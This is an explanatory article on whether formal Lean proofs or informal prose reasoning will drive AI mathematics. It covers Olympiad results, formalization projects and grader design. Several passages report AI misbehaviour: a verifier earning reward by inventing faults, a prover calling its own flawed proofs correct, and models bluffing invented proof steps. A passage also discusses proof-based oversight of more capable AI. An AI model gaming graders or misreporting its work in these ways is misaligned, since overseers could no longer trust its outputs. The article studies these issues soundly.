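# Formal proof in Lean or informal reasoning: which will drive AI mathematics?

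## Proofs a computer can check and proofs in ordinary language

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now prove mathematical theorems in two kinds of language. Some write formal proofs in a language such as Lean, and a computer can check every step. Others write informal proofs in the mixture of sentences and symbols used in mathematics journals, and a reader has to judge whether the argument holds. The word "informal" refers only to the language, so an informal proof can be completely rigorous. Almost every proof in the history of mathematics is informal.

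Researchers disagree about which approach will drive AI mathematics, partly because "drive" can mean different things. An AI mathematician may need to find a proof, get it checked, and help people understand it. It can look for an argument in prose, translate it into Lean for checking, and then explain it in prose. So someone who expects Lean to drive the field may be making either of two independent predictions: that AI systems will search for proofs in Lean, or only that mathematicians will not believe a machine's proof until Lean has verified it.

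### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks step by step whether a proof in its own formal language follows from the axioms. It contains no AI. Mathematicians use it more than any other proof assistant, and so do the companies that build AI for mathematics. A Lean file holds definitions, which fix what the terms mean; a statement, which uses those terms to make a claim; and a proof of the statement. A very small example fits on one line:

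`theorem two_add_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl`

The statement stands between the colon and the sign `:=`, and the proof comes after that sign. Here the proof is the single word `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which claims that both sides are the same number once Lean has worked out the addition. For a harder theorem, the author usually writes a series of commands, such as one to argue by induction, and Lean expands these into a complete chain of elementary steps. The kernel, a small core of the program, then checks the chain and accepts or rejects it. The result does not depend on whether a person or a language model wrote the commands, or on how confident the writer was.

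A proof that a computer can check needs more detail than one written for people. Axiom Math, a start-up whose system AxiomProver writes proofs in Lean, described in Axiom (2026) a proof that looks obvious to a person but took 2,054 lines of Lean and 518 minutes to generate. The company had not tried to shorten the file, so the line count overstates the necessary length, but a human reader would have accepted the same argument in far less space.

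Proofs in Lean build on its main library, Mathlib, rather than starting from the bare axioms. Mathlib supplies definitions and proved theorems that human experts have reviewed, and a new proof can cite any of them. The library matters for statements as much as for proofs, because a statement's meaning depends entirely on the definitions it uses.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, shows how this can go wrong in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena weblog. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard writes a short Lean version, which states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The code compiles, which means that it is a well-formed Lean statement. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and setting a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 gives 0 +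 0 = 0. The Lean statement is therefore false, although it looks like the famous theorem. It needs the added condition that a, b and c are greater than 0.

This slip does little harm, since the kernel will not accept a proof of a false statement. A slip that makes the statement trivially true is worse. Suppose the author had required a to be greater than 0 and, by mistake, also equal to 0. No value of a meets both conditions, so the statement would be true whatever it concluded, and Lean would accept a short proof of it. Lean checks only that a proof establishes the statement in the file. Someone who can read Lean has to check that the statement matches what its author intended, and this can take a lot of reading. Buzzard points to a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a well-known open problem in geometry, whose statement alone relies on more than 10,000 lines of code because Mathlib does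 not yet have the necessary definitions.

### How a model learns to write proofs in prose

A reasoning model is a general language model trained to work through a problem at length in ordinary language before it answers. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to produce attempts like the high-scoring ones.

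Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* how they trained NVIDIA's model Nemotron 3 Ultra to write proofs in prose. They picked 9,597 problems that the model solved in one, two or three of four attempts. Problems it always or never solved would have been useless, because the training needs some attempts to score higher than others. Each training batch held 16 attempts at each of 128 problems, or 2,048 attempts in all.

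The choice between Lean and prose depends heavily on how the model's work is scored. If a problem has a numerical answer, a program can compare the model's number with the right one using very little computation, though a bad argument can also reach the right number. If the model writes Lean, the kernel checks the proof. Neither method works for a proof in prose. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted on the programmer Willison's weblog, noted that Olympiad proofs run to pages and take experts hours to grade. Even at one hour per proof, one expert would need about a working year to grade a single NVIDIA training batch.

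Developers therefore use other models as graders, but these also make mistakes. NVIDIA entered its system in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students with a maximum score of 42. The system's internal verifiers scored its six proofs at roughly 32 points, and a separate jury of models, which the team ran afterwards, gave about the same total. The official human graders gave 30. The excess came entirely from two problems on which the human graders awarded one point each, and Moshkov and colleagues conclude that the model judges shared a blind spot. The error is small, but it is a problem for training because the separate jury did not catch it, and a model that learns from such judges could learn to write the arguments they wrongly accept.

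Autoformalization connects the two kinds of language. The term means translation by AI of informal statements or proofs into a formal language such as Lean. Translating a proof is comparatively safe, because the kernel will reject a faulty result. Translating a statement carries the risk in Buzzard's Fermat example: the translation may compile and mean something else. The method was already in large-scale use in 2024, when Google DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini model to turn about a million informal problems into Lean, as practice material for its formal prover AlphaProof. (A formal prover is an AI system that produces proofs in Lean or a similar language.)

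### The Olympiad as a common test

The IMO is the only well-known test on which AI developers have repeatedly tried both approaches. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems, each worth seven points.

AlphaProof attempted the 2024 IMO problems together with AlphaGeometry 2, a geometry system that pairs a language model with a symbolic engine. The two systems scored 28 points, one short of gold, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the contest's hardest, which only five students solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. People first translated the problems into formal language by hand, then AlphaProof found its proofs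 in Lean, and Lean checked them. Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, mathematicians with IMO gold medals, scored the solutions by the contest's rules. The systems had far more time than students get, solving one problem within minutes but taking up to three days on others.

A year later Google DeepMind switched to proofs in ordinary language. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points. It read the official problem texts and wrote prose proofs within the four-and-a-half-hour limit, and IMO coordinators graded them by the criteria they apply to students. OpenAI also scored 35 with an experimental reasoning model. In an announcement reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, its researcher Alexander Wei said the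 model worked from the official problem texts in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. OpenAI had three former IMO medallists grade the proofs. It had declined the organisers' invitation to a Lean version of the contest, according to remarks by Brown that Willison quotes. In both cases the system found the proof in prose, people checked it by reading, and the same text had to serve as the explanation.

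Some AI developers still used formal proof in the 2025 contest. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, described two such attempts in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. The start-up Harmonic published Lean proofs for five of the six problems, the same number that Google and OpenAI solved. ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, solved four, a silver-level result. Both formal attempts took days and needed the problems in a form the models could handle. Informal reasoning had become faster by 2025 and no longer needed a translator, but it did not solve more problems than Harmonic did.

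By July 2026, AI systems had reached the maximum IMO score of 42. The Chinese social media company RedNote did so with dots-note-3.0, which Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, describes as the lightest of a family of three models. Huawei also announced a perfect score for its system Celia. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit within a time limit. RedNote said that the rules forbade human intervention and that the IMO's organisers graded the solutions. Press accounts do not disclose how either system found its proofs or whether it used a proof assistant. NVIDIA's system worked entirely in prose, without a formal prover, and scored 30, one point above the gold cutoff, on the same official problems and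 under the same official graders.

On the formal side, Axiom Math reported 42 points for AxiomProver, with all six solutions checked in Lean. No person had to translate the problems this time. AxiomProver takes a problem in ordinary language and writes both the Lean statement and the proof, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). The two perfect scores therefore rest on different evidence. Official graders checked RedNote's solutions against the actual problems, though they could in principle have missed a gap. Lean's check rules out gaps in AxiomProver's proofs, but the proofs count towards an IMO score only if AxiomProver translated the six problems correctly.

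### How the scores were read

Reactions to the 2025 golds varied. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called them a "moon landing moment". The news report *DeepMind and OpenAI models solve maths problems at level of top students* said that a small rise in score since 2024 hid a "big paradigm shift". Willison was more impressed by a single model that finished in the allotted time, with no manual translation, than by the 2024 silver. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, by contrast, argued that models already on sale had most of the necessary ability and that the new results brought out this latent ability.

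The evidence for that claim is in dispute. The MathArena project had given the 2025 problems to publicly available models, and Riehl wrote that none of them produced a single completely correct solution. Epoch AI looked at MathArena's results and credited Gemini 2.5 Pro with solving one problem when the model could submit the best of four attempts. The number of attempts allowed can evidently determine whether a model counts as solving a problem.

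Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a former IMO gold medallist, said at the time that what an AI system can do depends on how it is tested, so results obtained under different conditions are hard to compare. Riehl gave the example of generating many solutions and submitting only the best, which she likened to letting several students work separately and then hand in one paper. Preparation also differed. Google gave Gemini a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints on approaching IMO questions. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, praised Gemini's proofs as clear and precise, but he also said that the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, how much computing power they used or whether humans had helped.

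NVIDIA's 2026 entry shows roughly how much one such condition, the time limit, can affect a score. The team let its system run past the deadline, and after nearly eight and a half hours of search it produced a better solution to Problem 6. Independent mathematicians unofficially gave this solution four points out of seven, without using the official marking scheme. By that grading, extra time alone would have raised the total from 30 to 33.

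How hard a problem is for a formal prover depends partly on how it is stated in Lean, which isn't an issue for systems that write proofs in ordinary language. Many IMO problems require both finding an answer and proving it, so a Lean statement that already contains the answer leaves only the proof. In 2024, AlphaProof had to find the answers itself. For the 2025 contest, a member of the Lean community (2025) published neutral Lean versions of the problems and urged researchers to test all Lean-based systems on such independent statements. Another member wondered how much the choice of formalization would affect the difficulty of Problem 1.

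Proofs in ordinary language have drawbacks too, since they can be hard to check and to follow. Wilkins (2025) reported in New Scientist that some mathematicians doubted whether outsiders could verify the companies' results, and that experts wanted formal proofs. A commenter on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* found Google's solutions polished and OpenAI's complete but written in "weird language".

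The 2026 results settle few of these arguments, and the contest is now much less useful for settling them, because a test can't rank two methods that both answer every question correctly. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 problems to AxiomProver's maker and to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported that all four scored 42, the maximum. Even cheap models now do well. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, a software company's account of its own test, reports a gold-level score for a DeepSeek model on an exam where the median student scored 16.

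The approaches may well still differ in cost or in how well they handle unfamiliar mathematics, but such differences cannot be seen from two scores of 42. IMO problems are short, have known solutions, and can be stated without advanced theory. Research problems often have none of these features. Buzzard, who won an IMO gold medal as a schoolboy, recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge he was "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there".

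## The case for building AI mathematics on Lean

Supporters of formal proof point out that research problems have no answer key and that often only a handful of people can judge an attempt at one. A system that writes in Lean can attempt a theorem thousands of times, check every attempt with Lean's kernel, and learn from the ones that pass. Unless the kernel itself has a fault, a wrong proof earns no reward, however convincing it looks. No person or model has to read the proofs, so the system can keep training on its own attempts as long as it has statements to try and enough computing power.

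The precedent is AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself. It needed no human teacher because the rules of each game determine who has won. Lean gives mathematics something close to such a rule, because it can automatically check whether a formal proof is valid.

### How AlphaProof learns

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Thomas Hubert and colleagues, Nature, November 2025) describes the method behind Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. AlphaProof's network first trains on a large body of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from proofs that people wrote in Lean. Each step pairs the state of an unfinished proof (what may be assumed and what remains to be shown) with the command the proof's writer entered next.

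The system then needs far more problems than people have written in Lean. Gemini supplies them by translating informal problems, many of them several times, into roughly 80 million Lean statements. Mistranslation does little harm at this stage, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can practise trying to prove or disprove.

Suppose the search has to prove that the numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2. A command to argue by induction replaces this goal with two smaller ones, the claim for n = 0 and the step from any n to n + 1. At each state, the network suggests several commands and estimates how much work would remain after each. A search program tries the promising ones, and Lean returns either a new state or an error for each command tried. When a command leaves two goals, as induction does, the search has to prove both.

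When Lean accepts a complete proof or disproof, the commands in it become training examples. Every command carries a small penalty, which favours short proofs. The improved network then solves statements that the earlier one could not, and those proofs train it further.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof runs the same training loop again at test time, on a single problem and a very large number of its variants. A language model writes the variants, which include special cases, generalisations and possible lemmas. This is why AlphaProof spent days on some of the 2024 IMO problems. It searched for proofs and checked them in Lean, and wrote no explanation in prose.

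The variants make up for a weakness in the reward. The kernel gives no partial credit, so a proof with one missing step scores the same as nonsense. If every attempt at a hard theorem fails, the system learns nothing, just as NVIDIA's prose model would have learned nothing from problems it never solved. A grader that can't be fooled is useful only if the system can already solve some of the problems it is given, and much of the engineering in formal provers goes into making sure it can.

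### Subgoals, lemmas and the mathematical literature

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2025, gets its easier problems by splitting a theorem into pieces. A general model, DeepSeek-V3, plans the proof in prose and writes the plan in Lean as a chain of intermediate claims, with placeholders for their proofs. A much smaller prover works on the claims one at a time. Once it has proved every claim, Lean's kernel can check the whole proof, and DeepSeek trains its final prover on the finished Lean proof and the prose plan. That prover solved 88.9% of the test problems in miniF2F, a collection of school competition problems in Lean, but only 49 of 658 in PutnamBench, which draws on a university competition.

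Harmonic's system Aristotle, which produced the company's five Lean proofs at the 2025 IMO, divides the work in a similar way. A reasoning model drafts an argument in prose, breaks it into lemmas and translates them into Lean, where a search program tries to prove them. Harmonic says its aim is "mathematical superintelligence", meaning a system that outperforms people at mathematics and supplies computer-verified proofs with its answers. Both designs use prose to find the outline of a proof and Lean to fill in and check the details. Their use of prose gives some support to the case for informal reasoning, since a purely formal search would not need the outline.

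Christian Szegedy, a computer scientist then at Google, proposed a larger programme in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2020), in which AI would learn to reason by translating the mathematical literature into a formal language. The translator would supply the prover with new theorems, and a stronger prover would help the translator fill in the steps that human authors skip, so each would improve the other with little human help. According to a 2023 New York Times article by Siobhan Roberts, Szegedy predicted in 2019 that within a decade a computer would match or exceed the best human mathematicians at solving problems, and he later moved the date up to 2026.

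The revised date has held up well. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI also announced solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that blow up in finite time, which settles one of the Millennium Prize problems. Szegedy expected models to gain this ability by translating the mathematical literature into Lean, but so far the ability has mostly come first. OpenAI's model set out the unit distance argument in prose, and other systems translated it into Lean afterwards. Large-scale translation of the literature began in earnest only in the second half of 2026, when general models were already strong at mathematics.

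### Why supporters distrust prose

*Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), a position paper by academic researchers, calls the formal approach "indispensable" for the next stage of AI mathematics. It observes that most earlier work had borrowed methods from language processing and trained large models on carefully chosen mathematical text. Those methods suit school mathematics, where worked solutions are plentiful and a program can often mark the final number. At the research frontier, there is little text to learn from, and the proof itself must be checked. A proof assistant can verify the reasoning and return feedback automatically at any level of mathematics. The paper's claim has held up much better for checking proofs than for finding them, where "indispensable" now looks too strong because prose models won IMO gold medals within a year of the paper and went on to solve research problems.

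Buzzard's reasons are more practical. On his Xena blog in October 2025, he complained that language models rarely admit to being stuck. A model that cannot get from one line of a proof to the next tends to invent a plausible step, and a single invented step breaks the proof because later steps depend on it.

Buzzard has since acted on this view. In July 2026 a mathematician sent him a 12-page document in which OpenAI's model Sol claimed to answer a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's. In an ordinary group with n elements, combining any element with itself n times gives the identity. Grothendieck had asked whether the same holds for group schemes, the counterpart of groups in algebraic geometry, and Sol gave a counterexample of order 4. Buzzard recounts in Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* that he refused to read AI-written informal mathematics and asked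 for a Lean version. Four hours later he had a 1,076-line translation by Anthropic's model Fable. He took less than five minutes to confirm that the statement was the right one and that the proof compiled, which established that the counterexample was correct. Sol had presented it in prose, and Buzzard's account does not cover how the model searched for it.

The same post gives an example of the danger of relying on prose. Buzzard had two language models write an exposition of some classic papers, read it through, and passed it to a company testing a formalization tool. The tool found an explicit counterexample to one of the claims. The models had described a standard construction wrongly, and Buzzard, an expert in the area, had missed the mistake.

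Some AI safety researchers want to use this kind of check well beyond mathematics. If an AI system can produce arguments that no person can follow, people might still oversee it by demanding a proof that a simple program can verify. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that this is how people could control systems much more capable than themselves. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) says that people would still have to read the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, which are usually far shorter than the proof. Miranda also warns that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof, because people will believe it. This problem is harder to avoid outside mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, but there is no agreed formal definition of a safe AI system.

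### The missing definitions

Buzzard could check the Grothendieck counterexample in five minutes because Mathlib already defined every concept in its statement. Mathlib lacked some of the definitions needed to state most current research, and Buzzard has pressed this objection harder than anyone. A reasoning model can start work on a problem as soon as someone describes it in words, but a formal prover needs someone to define every term in Lean first.

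His team measured the gap by going through about 250 recent papers in the Annals of Mathematics, one of the field's most prestigious journals, and listing each definition that Mathlib lacked. They had hoped to find a few that recurred often and start with those, but none came up as many as 20 times. The missing definitions ranged from Shimura varieties, which are central to modern number theory, to knots.

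In *O(1000) definitions for Annals* (Commelin, Kudryashov and Buzzard, 2026), a discussion on the Lean community's chat server, Buzzard thought that fewer than 1,000 key definitions would be enough to state essentially all of modern mathematics. Johan Commelin would have guessed at least ten times as many. Joseph Myers put the total for mathematics as a whole at 10,000 or more, because the Annals publishes little in some fields, such as graph theory. They disagreed partly about what to count. Robin Carlier thought that one entry on Buzzard's list, a form of K-theory, was at least a hundred intermediate definitions away from Mathlib. A definition is also of little use until someone proves the basic facts about it. David Holmes easily defined abelian schemes but struggled to prove that they are commutative, one of the first facts about them in a textbook.

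By August, according to Xena's *The Annals Challenge*, the team had written Lean statements of the results of about 20% of papers published in the Annals since 2020. Buzzard called getting anywhere near 100% "a formidable challenge". The objection was clearly sound at that point, at least while people were writing the definitions.

AI systems have begun to formalize theory that Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, lacks. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture relies on global class field theory, a part of number theory whose proofs take more than 100 pages. In 2025 Buzzard thought that formalizing this theory was a fantasy. In June 2026 Boris Alexeev of OpenAI used Sol to formalize the whole disproof from the axioms up, including class field theory. Sol wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks, whereas Mathlib had taken nine years to reach 2.3 million.

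Fermat's Last Theorem followed in September. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that its model Claude wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days, a job people had expected to take years. The proof has 13 million lines and about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Claude followed a later exposition of the prose proof that Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor found in the 1990s. Lean checked Claude's proof, and Anthropic published a written walk-through for human readers. Claude is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic doesn't mention any special training as a formal prover.

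The first attempts failed because the dozens of Claude agents lost track of the project and stopped coordinating well. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which theorems depend on which, so agents can see what to prove next and what they may reuse. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a day-by-day account of the run, adds that agents usually checked whether a statement was true before any of them tried to prove it, and caught several false ones. People occasionally set priorities but wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents also built on human work, using Mathlib and adapting 106 files from earlier projects, including Buzzard's.

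Axiom went further in October with the classification of finite simple groups, the groups from which all finite groups are built. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by some 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), engineers and mathematicians directed swarms of AI agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. Here too, people had worked out the proof in prose decades earlier, and Lean checked the translation.

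The two projects answer Buzzard's objection to different degrees. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only whole numbers, powers and addition. Claude had to define much advanced number theory along the way, but nobody needs to trust those definitions. Even if one were wrong, the kernel would still guarantee the final statement, which a separate program matched against Mathlib's own version. The classification is a list of groups, so its statement is only as good as the definitions of those groups. Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-written library. He reported on Xena in November that he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the ones for the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that fit no family. AI can now write missing definitions faster than people can review them.

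### Whether anyone will use the code

One can also accept that the proofs are correct but question their purpose. Buzzard compiled Anthropic's code and confirmed the result, then wrote in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that mathematically it "tells us essentially nothing", since he had already been 99.9% sure of the theorem. He is continuing his own formalization, which follows a more modern proof and which he intends to add number theory to Mathlib and help people explore the argument. Anthropic's code takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib on a machine with 96 processor cores, and Anthropic says most of it is not yet in a form that could be accepted into Mathlib.

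Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, judge that this code "probably has little ongoing value". They also discuss an earlier case. In February 2026 Math, Inc., a start-up that Szegedy co-founded, used AI to formalize Maryna Viazovska's results on the densest packing of spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Viazovska's university, EPFL, presents this as a collaboration between mathematicians and AI tools in *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* (2026). Avigad and colleagues say that Math, Inc. "tried to hijack" an existing project. They say the project's members found the AI-written code for dimension 8 so hard to clean up that they discarded it and redid the work, still with AI's help.

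The criticism has less force where the published proof contains mistakes. Translating the classification into Lean exposed 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that Axiom had to resolve, besides many misprints and dropped conditions. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) describes a problem in a published argument and a different route around it, which group theorists can use without reading the code. Correctness alone also mattered for the Navier–Stokes result, which OpenAI published with a prose proof and a Lean version. Mathematicians objected to how the company had obtained the result, but Avigad and colleagues see little doubt that it is correct. They also call the prose proof mostly incomprehensible, so Lean was used to check the result, but neither version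 explains it.

These critics still want a comprehensive Lean library that people can use, and they expect AI systems to write formal proofs as they work, testing each idea in Lean and dropping the ones that fail. Anthropic reports that Claude already appears to do something like this, using partial Lean proofs to test its hypotheses while looking for new results, much as it would run a numerical simulation. If this practice spreads, Lean will help AI systems find proofs as well as check them. These systems would still reason in prose and use Lean when it is useful, whereas AlphaProof searches entirely in Lean.

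Axiom has tried to build the kind of library the critics want. Its *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a Lean translation, released in November 2026, of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. The translation has about 16 million lines, and labels link each Lean entry to the passage it came from. Its subjects include algebraic stacks and several kinds of cohomology, all of which were on Buzzard's February list. Axiom designed the library for reuse, but much software designed for reuse is never reused, so the evidence will be whether other mathematicians build on it.

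Outside funders support both formal proof and informal reasoning. The non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy supports Buzzard's work on the Annals with a grant and runs the AI for Math Fund, which pays for shared tools, datasets and research. Through its expMath programme, the American defence research agency DARPA pays teams to build an AI "co-author" that can break problems into lemmas and translate between prose and formal proof. The AIMO Prize, a $10 million fund from the trading firm XTX Markets, rewards openly shared models for solving Olympiad problems, and its main prize calls for solutions that people can read.

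## The case for reasoning in ordinary language

Mathematicians have written down nearly everything they know in prose, and far less mathematics exists in Lean. The first stage of training a general language model uses a great deal of this prose, including theorems from every field, before anyone trains the model to prove one. Supporters of informal reasoning therefore want models to reason in the language that makes up most of their mathematical training data.

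Prose also lets a writer leave out detail. In *Thinking Machines*, a review of both approaches, Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026) point out that even very rigorous prose proofs omit large amounts of logical detail. A system that searches in Lean has to supply that detail on every attempt, including the many that fail, while one that works in prose can sketch an idea, find the flaw and drop it. It also doesn't have to wait for someone to add missing definitions to Mathlib.

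The last part of the argument is that general reasoning skill carries over between fields. When OpenAI announced its gold-level IMO result in July 2025, a member of the Lean community stressed that the model had not used Lean and that its method was completely general. This member expected the same tools to serve both school students and researchers in the most abstract parts of number theory. OpenAI's results in 2026 have largely borne out that prediction, which was a bold one to make from six contest problems.

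Albert Jiang wrote his doctoral thesis on AI for formal mathematics, then joined the French company Mistral AI to work on reasoning in ordinary language. In an essay, he gives mainly practical reasons for the switch. He argues that doing mathematics well takes a frontier model, and that the companies building those models will not adopt formal methods until that is the easiest way to make progress. Informal reasoning also still improves a great deal with scale. The next general model could therefore overtake a formal system built on a weaker model, as BERT and GPT-3 overtook many specialised language systems.

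Jiang also questions the common assumption that checking a proof is easier than finding one. It holds for people, but models have seen far fewer examples of checking than of proving, so checking may be just as hard for them. This doubt weakens his own case for informal reasoning more than it weakens the case for Lean. Lean's kernel is an ordinary program and needs no examples, whereas a developer who trains a model on prose proofs usually needs another model to grade them.

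He does not claim that prose will be enough, and expects that developers may eventually have to build a formal system with translation to and from prose. He would count his work a success if it made people realise sooner that formal tools are crucial. He argues that general ability comes first and formal tools later. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem followed that order, since a general-purpose model produced it.

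### Three laboratories change course

OpenAI started with formal proof. Its GPT-f (2020) wrote proofs for Metamath, a proof assistant older and simpler than Lean. Polu (2022) explained that formal mathematics is attractive because it resembles a game, in that a program can decide whether an attempt has succeeded, but has a far wider scope. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) describes the next step, a Lean prover that solved a range of school competition problems and two adapted from the IMO.

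Three years later OpenAI reached IMO gold without a proof assistant. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* says that three people did the work in two months, using general-purpose reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks. That choice makes sense for a company that sells a general model, because most of what customers want, such as a legal argument or a research plan, can't be checked by a proof assistant. A training method that works for prose proofs might work for those too. The model also reported that it could not solve the sixth problem, so Buzzard's complaint that language models bluff when they are stuck did not apply there.

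Google DeepMind moved from AlphaProof to Gemini Deep Think in one year. In its 2025 announcement, the company emphasised that Gemini, unlike AlphaProof, did not need human translators or days of computing. It remained interested in formal proof and published AlphaProof's method in Nature four months after Gemini's prose result.

In April 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which writes proofs in Lean. In November it released DeepSeekMath-V2, which writes them in prose. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) criticise the usual way of training models on mathematics, which is to reward a correct final answer. That reward took models from poor to near-perfect scores on short-answer contests within a year. But it ignores the reasoning, and it can't be used for the many theorems that have no numerical answer. Models trained this way still wrote invalid proofs and often accepted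 proofs with obvious flaws. Lean would have supplied a reliable reward, but DeepSeek instead tried to train a model to check prose proofs reliably, because people can find mistakes in a proof without a reference solution and a model might learn to do the same.

### How DeepSeek trains one model to mark another

DeepSeek began by collecting 17,503 contest problems that call for proofs and having an existing model attempt them. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the attempts. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one.

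A second model, the verifier, then learned to read a problem and a proof, list the proof's faults and give it a score. Its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the expert's. For example, if the expert gave 0.5 and the verifier gave 1, its reward was 0.5.

The verifier can earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score but justifying it with faults that do not exist. DeepSeek closed this loophole with another model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the faults in the verifier's report are real and whether they justify the score. Mathematicians graded a set of reports to train it. DeepSeek then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so an invented fault lowered the reward even when the score was right. On proofs held back for testing, the meta-verifier's average grade for the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's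 scores stayed as accurate as before.

DeepSeek then used the verifier to train the model that writes the proofs. At first this model declared its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found errors in them. DeepSeek therefore made it assess each proof after writing it, and rewarded both the proof and the assessment. The proof's score has a weight of 0.76 in the total reward, and the assessment's has a weight of 0.24. The assessment is rewarded only if the score it gives matches the verifier's and the faults it lists are real.

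The weights favor honest self-assessment. A model scores 0 if it writes a worthless proof and calls it perfect, but 0.24 if it correctly explains why the same proof fails. A correct proof with an accurate assessment scores 1. The best strategy is therefore to look for faults and fix them before submitting.

As the proofs improved, their mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new marked examples. Human marking was too slow, so DeepSeek automated it. The verifier reads each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every reported fault by majority vote. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the reports that give the lowest score, the proof receives that score. If it confirms no faults, the proof receives 1. DeepSeek discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. This procedure replaced human marking entirely in the last two rounds of training, and its marks agreed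 well with those of experts in spot checks.

For hard contest problems, the finished model starts with 64 proofs and reads each one 64 times. It then rewrites the best proofs using the faults it found, for up to 16 rounds, and stops early if a proof passes all 64 readings. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for university students, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with the best human score of 90. It also reached gold level at the 2025 IMO. The model found and checked these proofs in prose, and mathematicians then read the top-ranked ones to confirm the scores.

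These results show that a prose grader can be good enough to train on, though it is still not equivalent to Lean's kernel. One model reading a proof 64 times is a weaker check than 64 independent readers because it may miss the same mistake every time, much as NVIDIA's model judges shared a blind spot at the 2026 IMO. Shao and colleagues also found that the hardest IMO-level problems remained difficult for their model.

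### Right answers and right proofs

Much of the public evidence for informal reasoning comes from tests that grade final answers rather than proofs. The best known is FrontierMath, which Epoch AI launched in November 2024. Mathematicians wrote new problems for it and kept most of them unpublished so that models could not have seen the answers in training. Tiers 1 to 3 range from advanced undergraduate level to early research, and Tier 4 is a smaller set of research-level problems that can take specialists weeks. Every answer is a number or another definite object that a program can check. At launch, the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems.

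The format makes it possible to mark very hard mathematics quickly and objectively, which neither Lean nor human graders could easily do. However, the marking program does not check the argument. Buzzard has mocked this kind of test by proposing a program that prints every integer until one of them is right. FrontierMath guards against such guessing because its answers are hard to guess and a model cannot submit an endless list. But someone has to know the right answer to stop Buzzard's program, and on an open problem nobody does, so a mathematician can judge a proposed answer only by the argument for it.

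A high FrontierMath score is therefore good evidence that a model can solve advanced mathematics problems, but weaker evidence that it can write a proof other people can rely on. Stronger evidence comes from open problems, where early results were mixed.

### From finding papers to finding proofs

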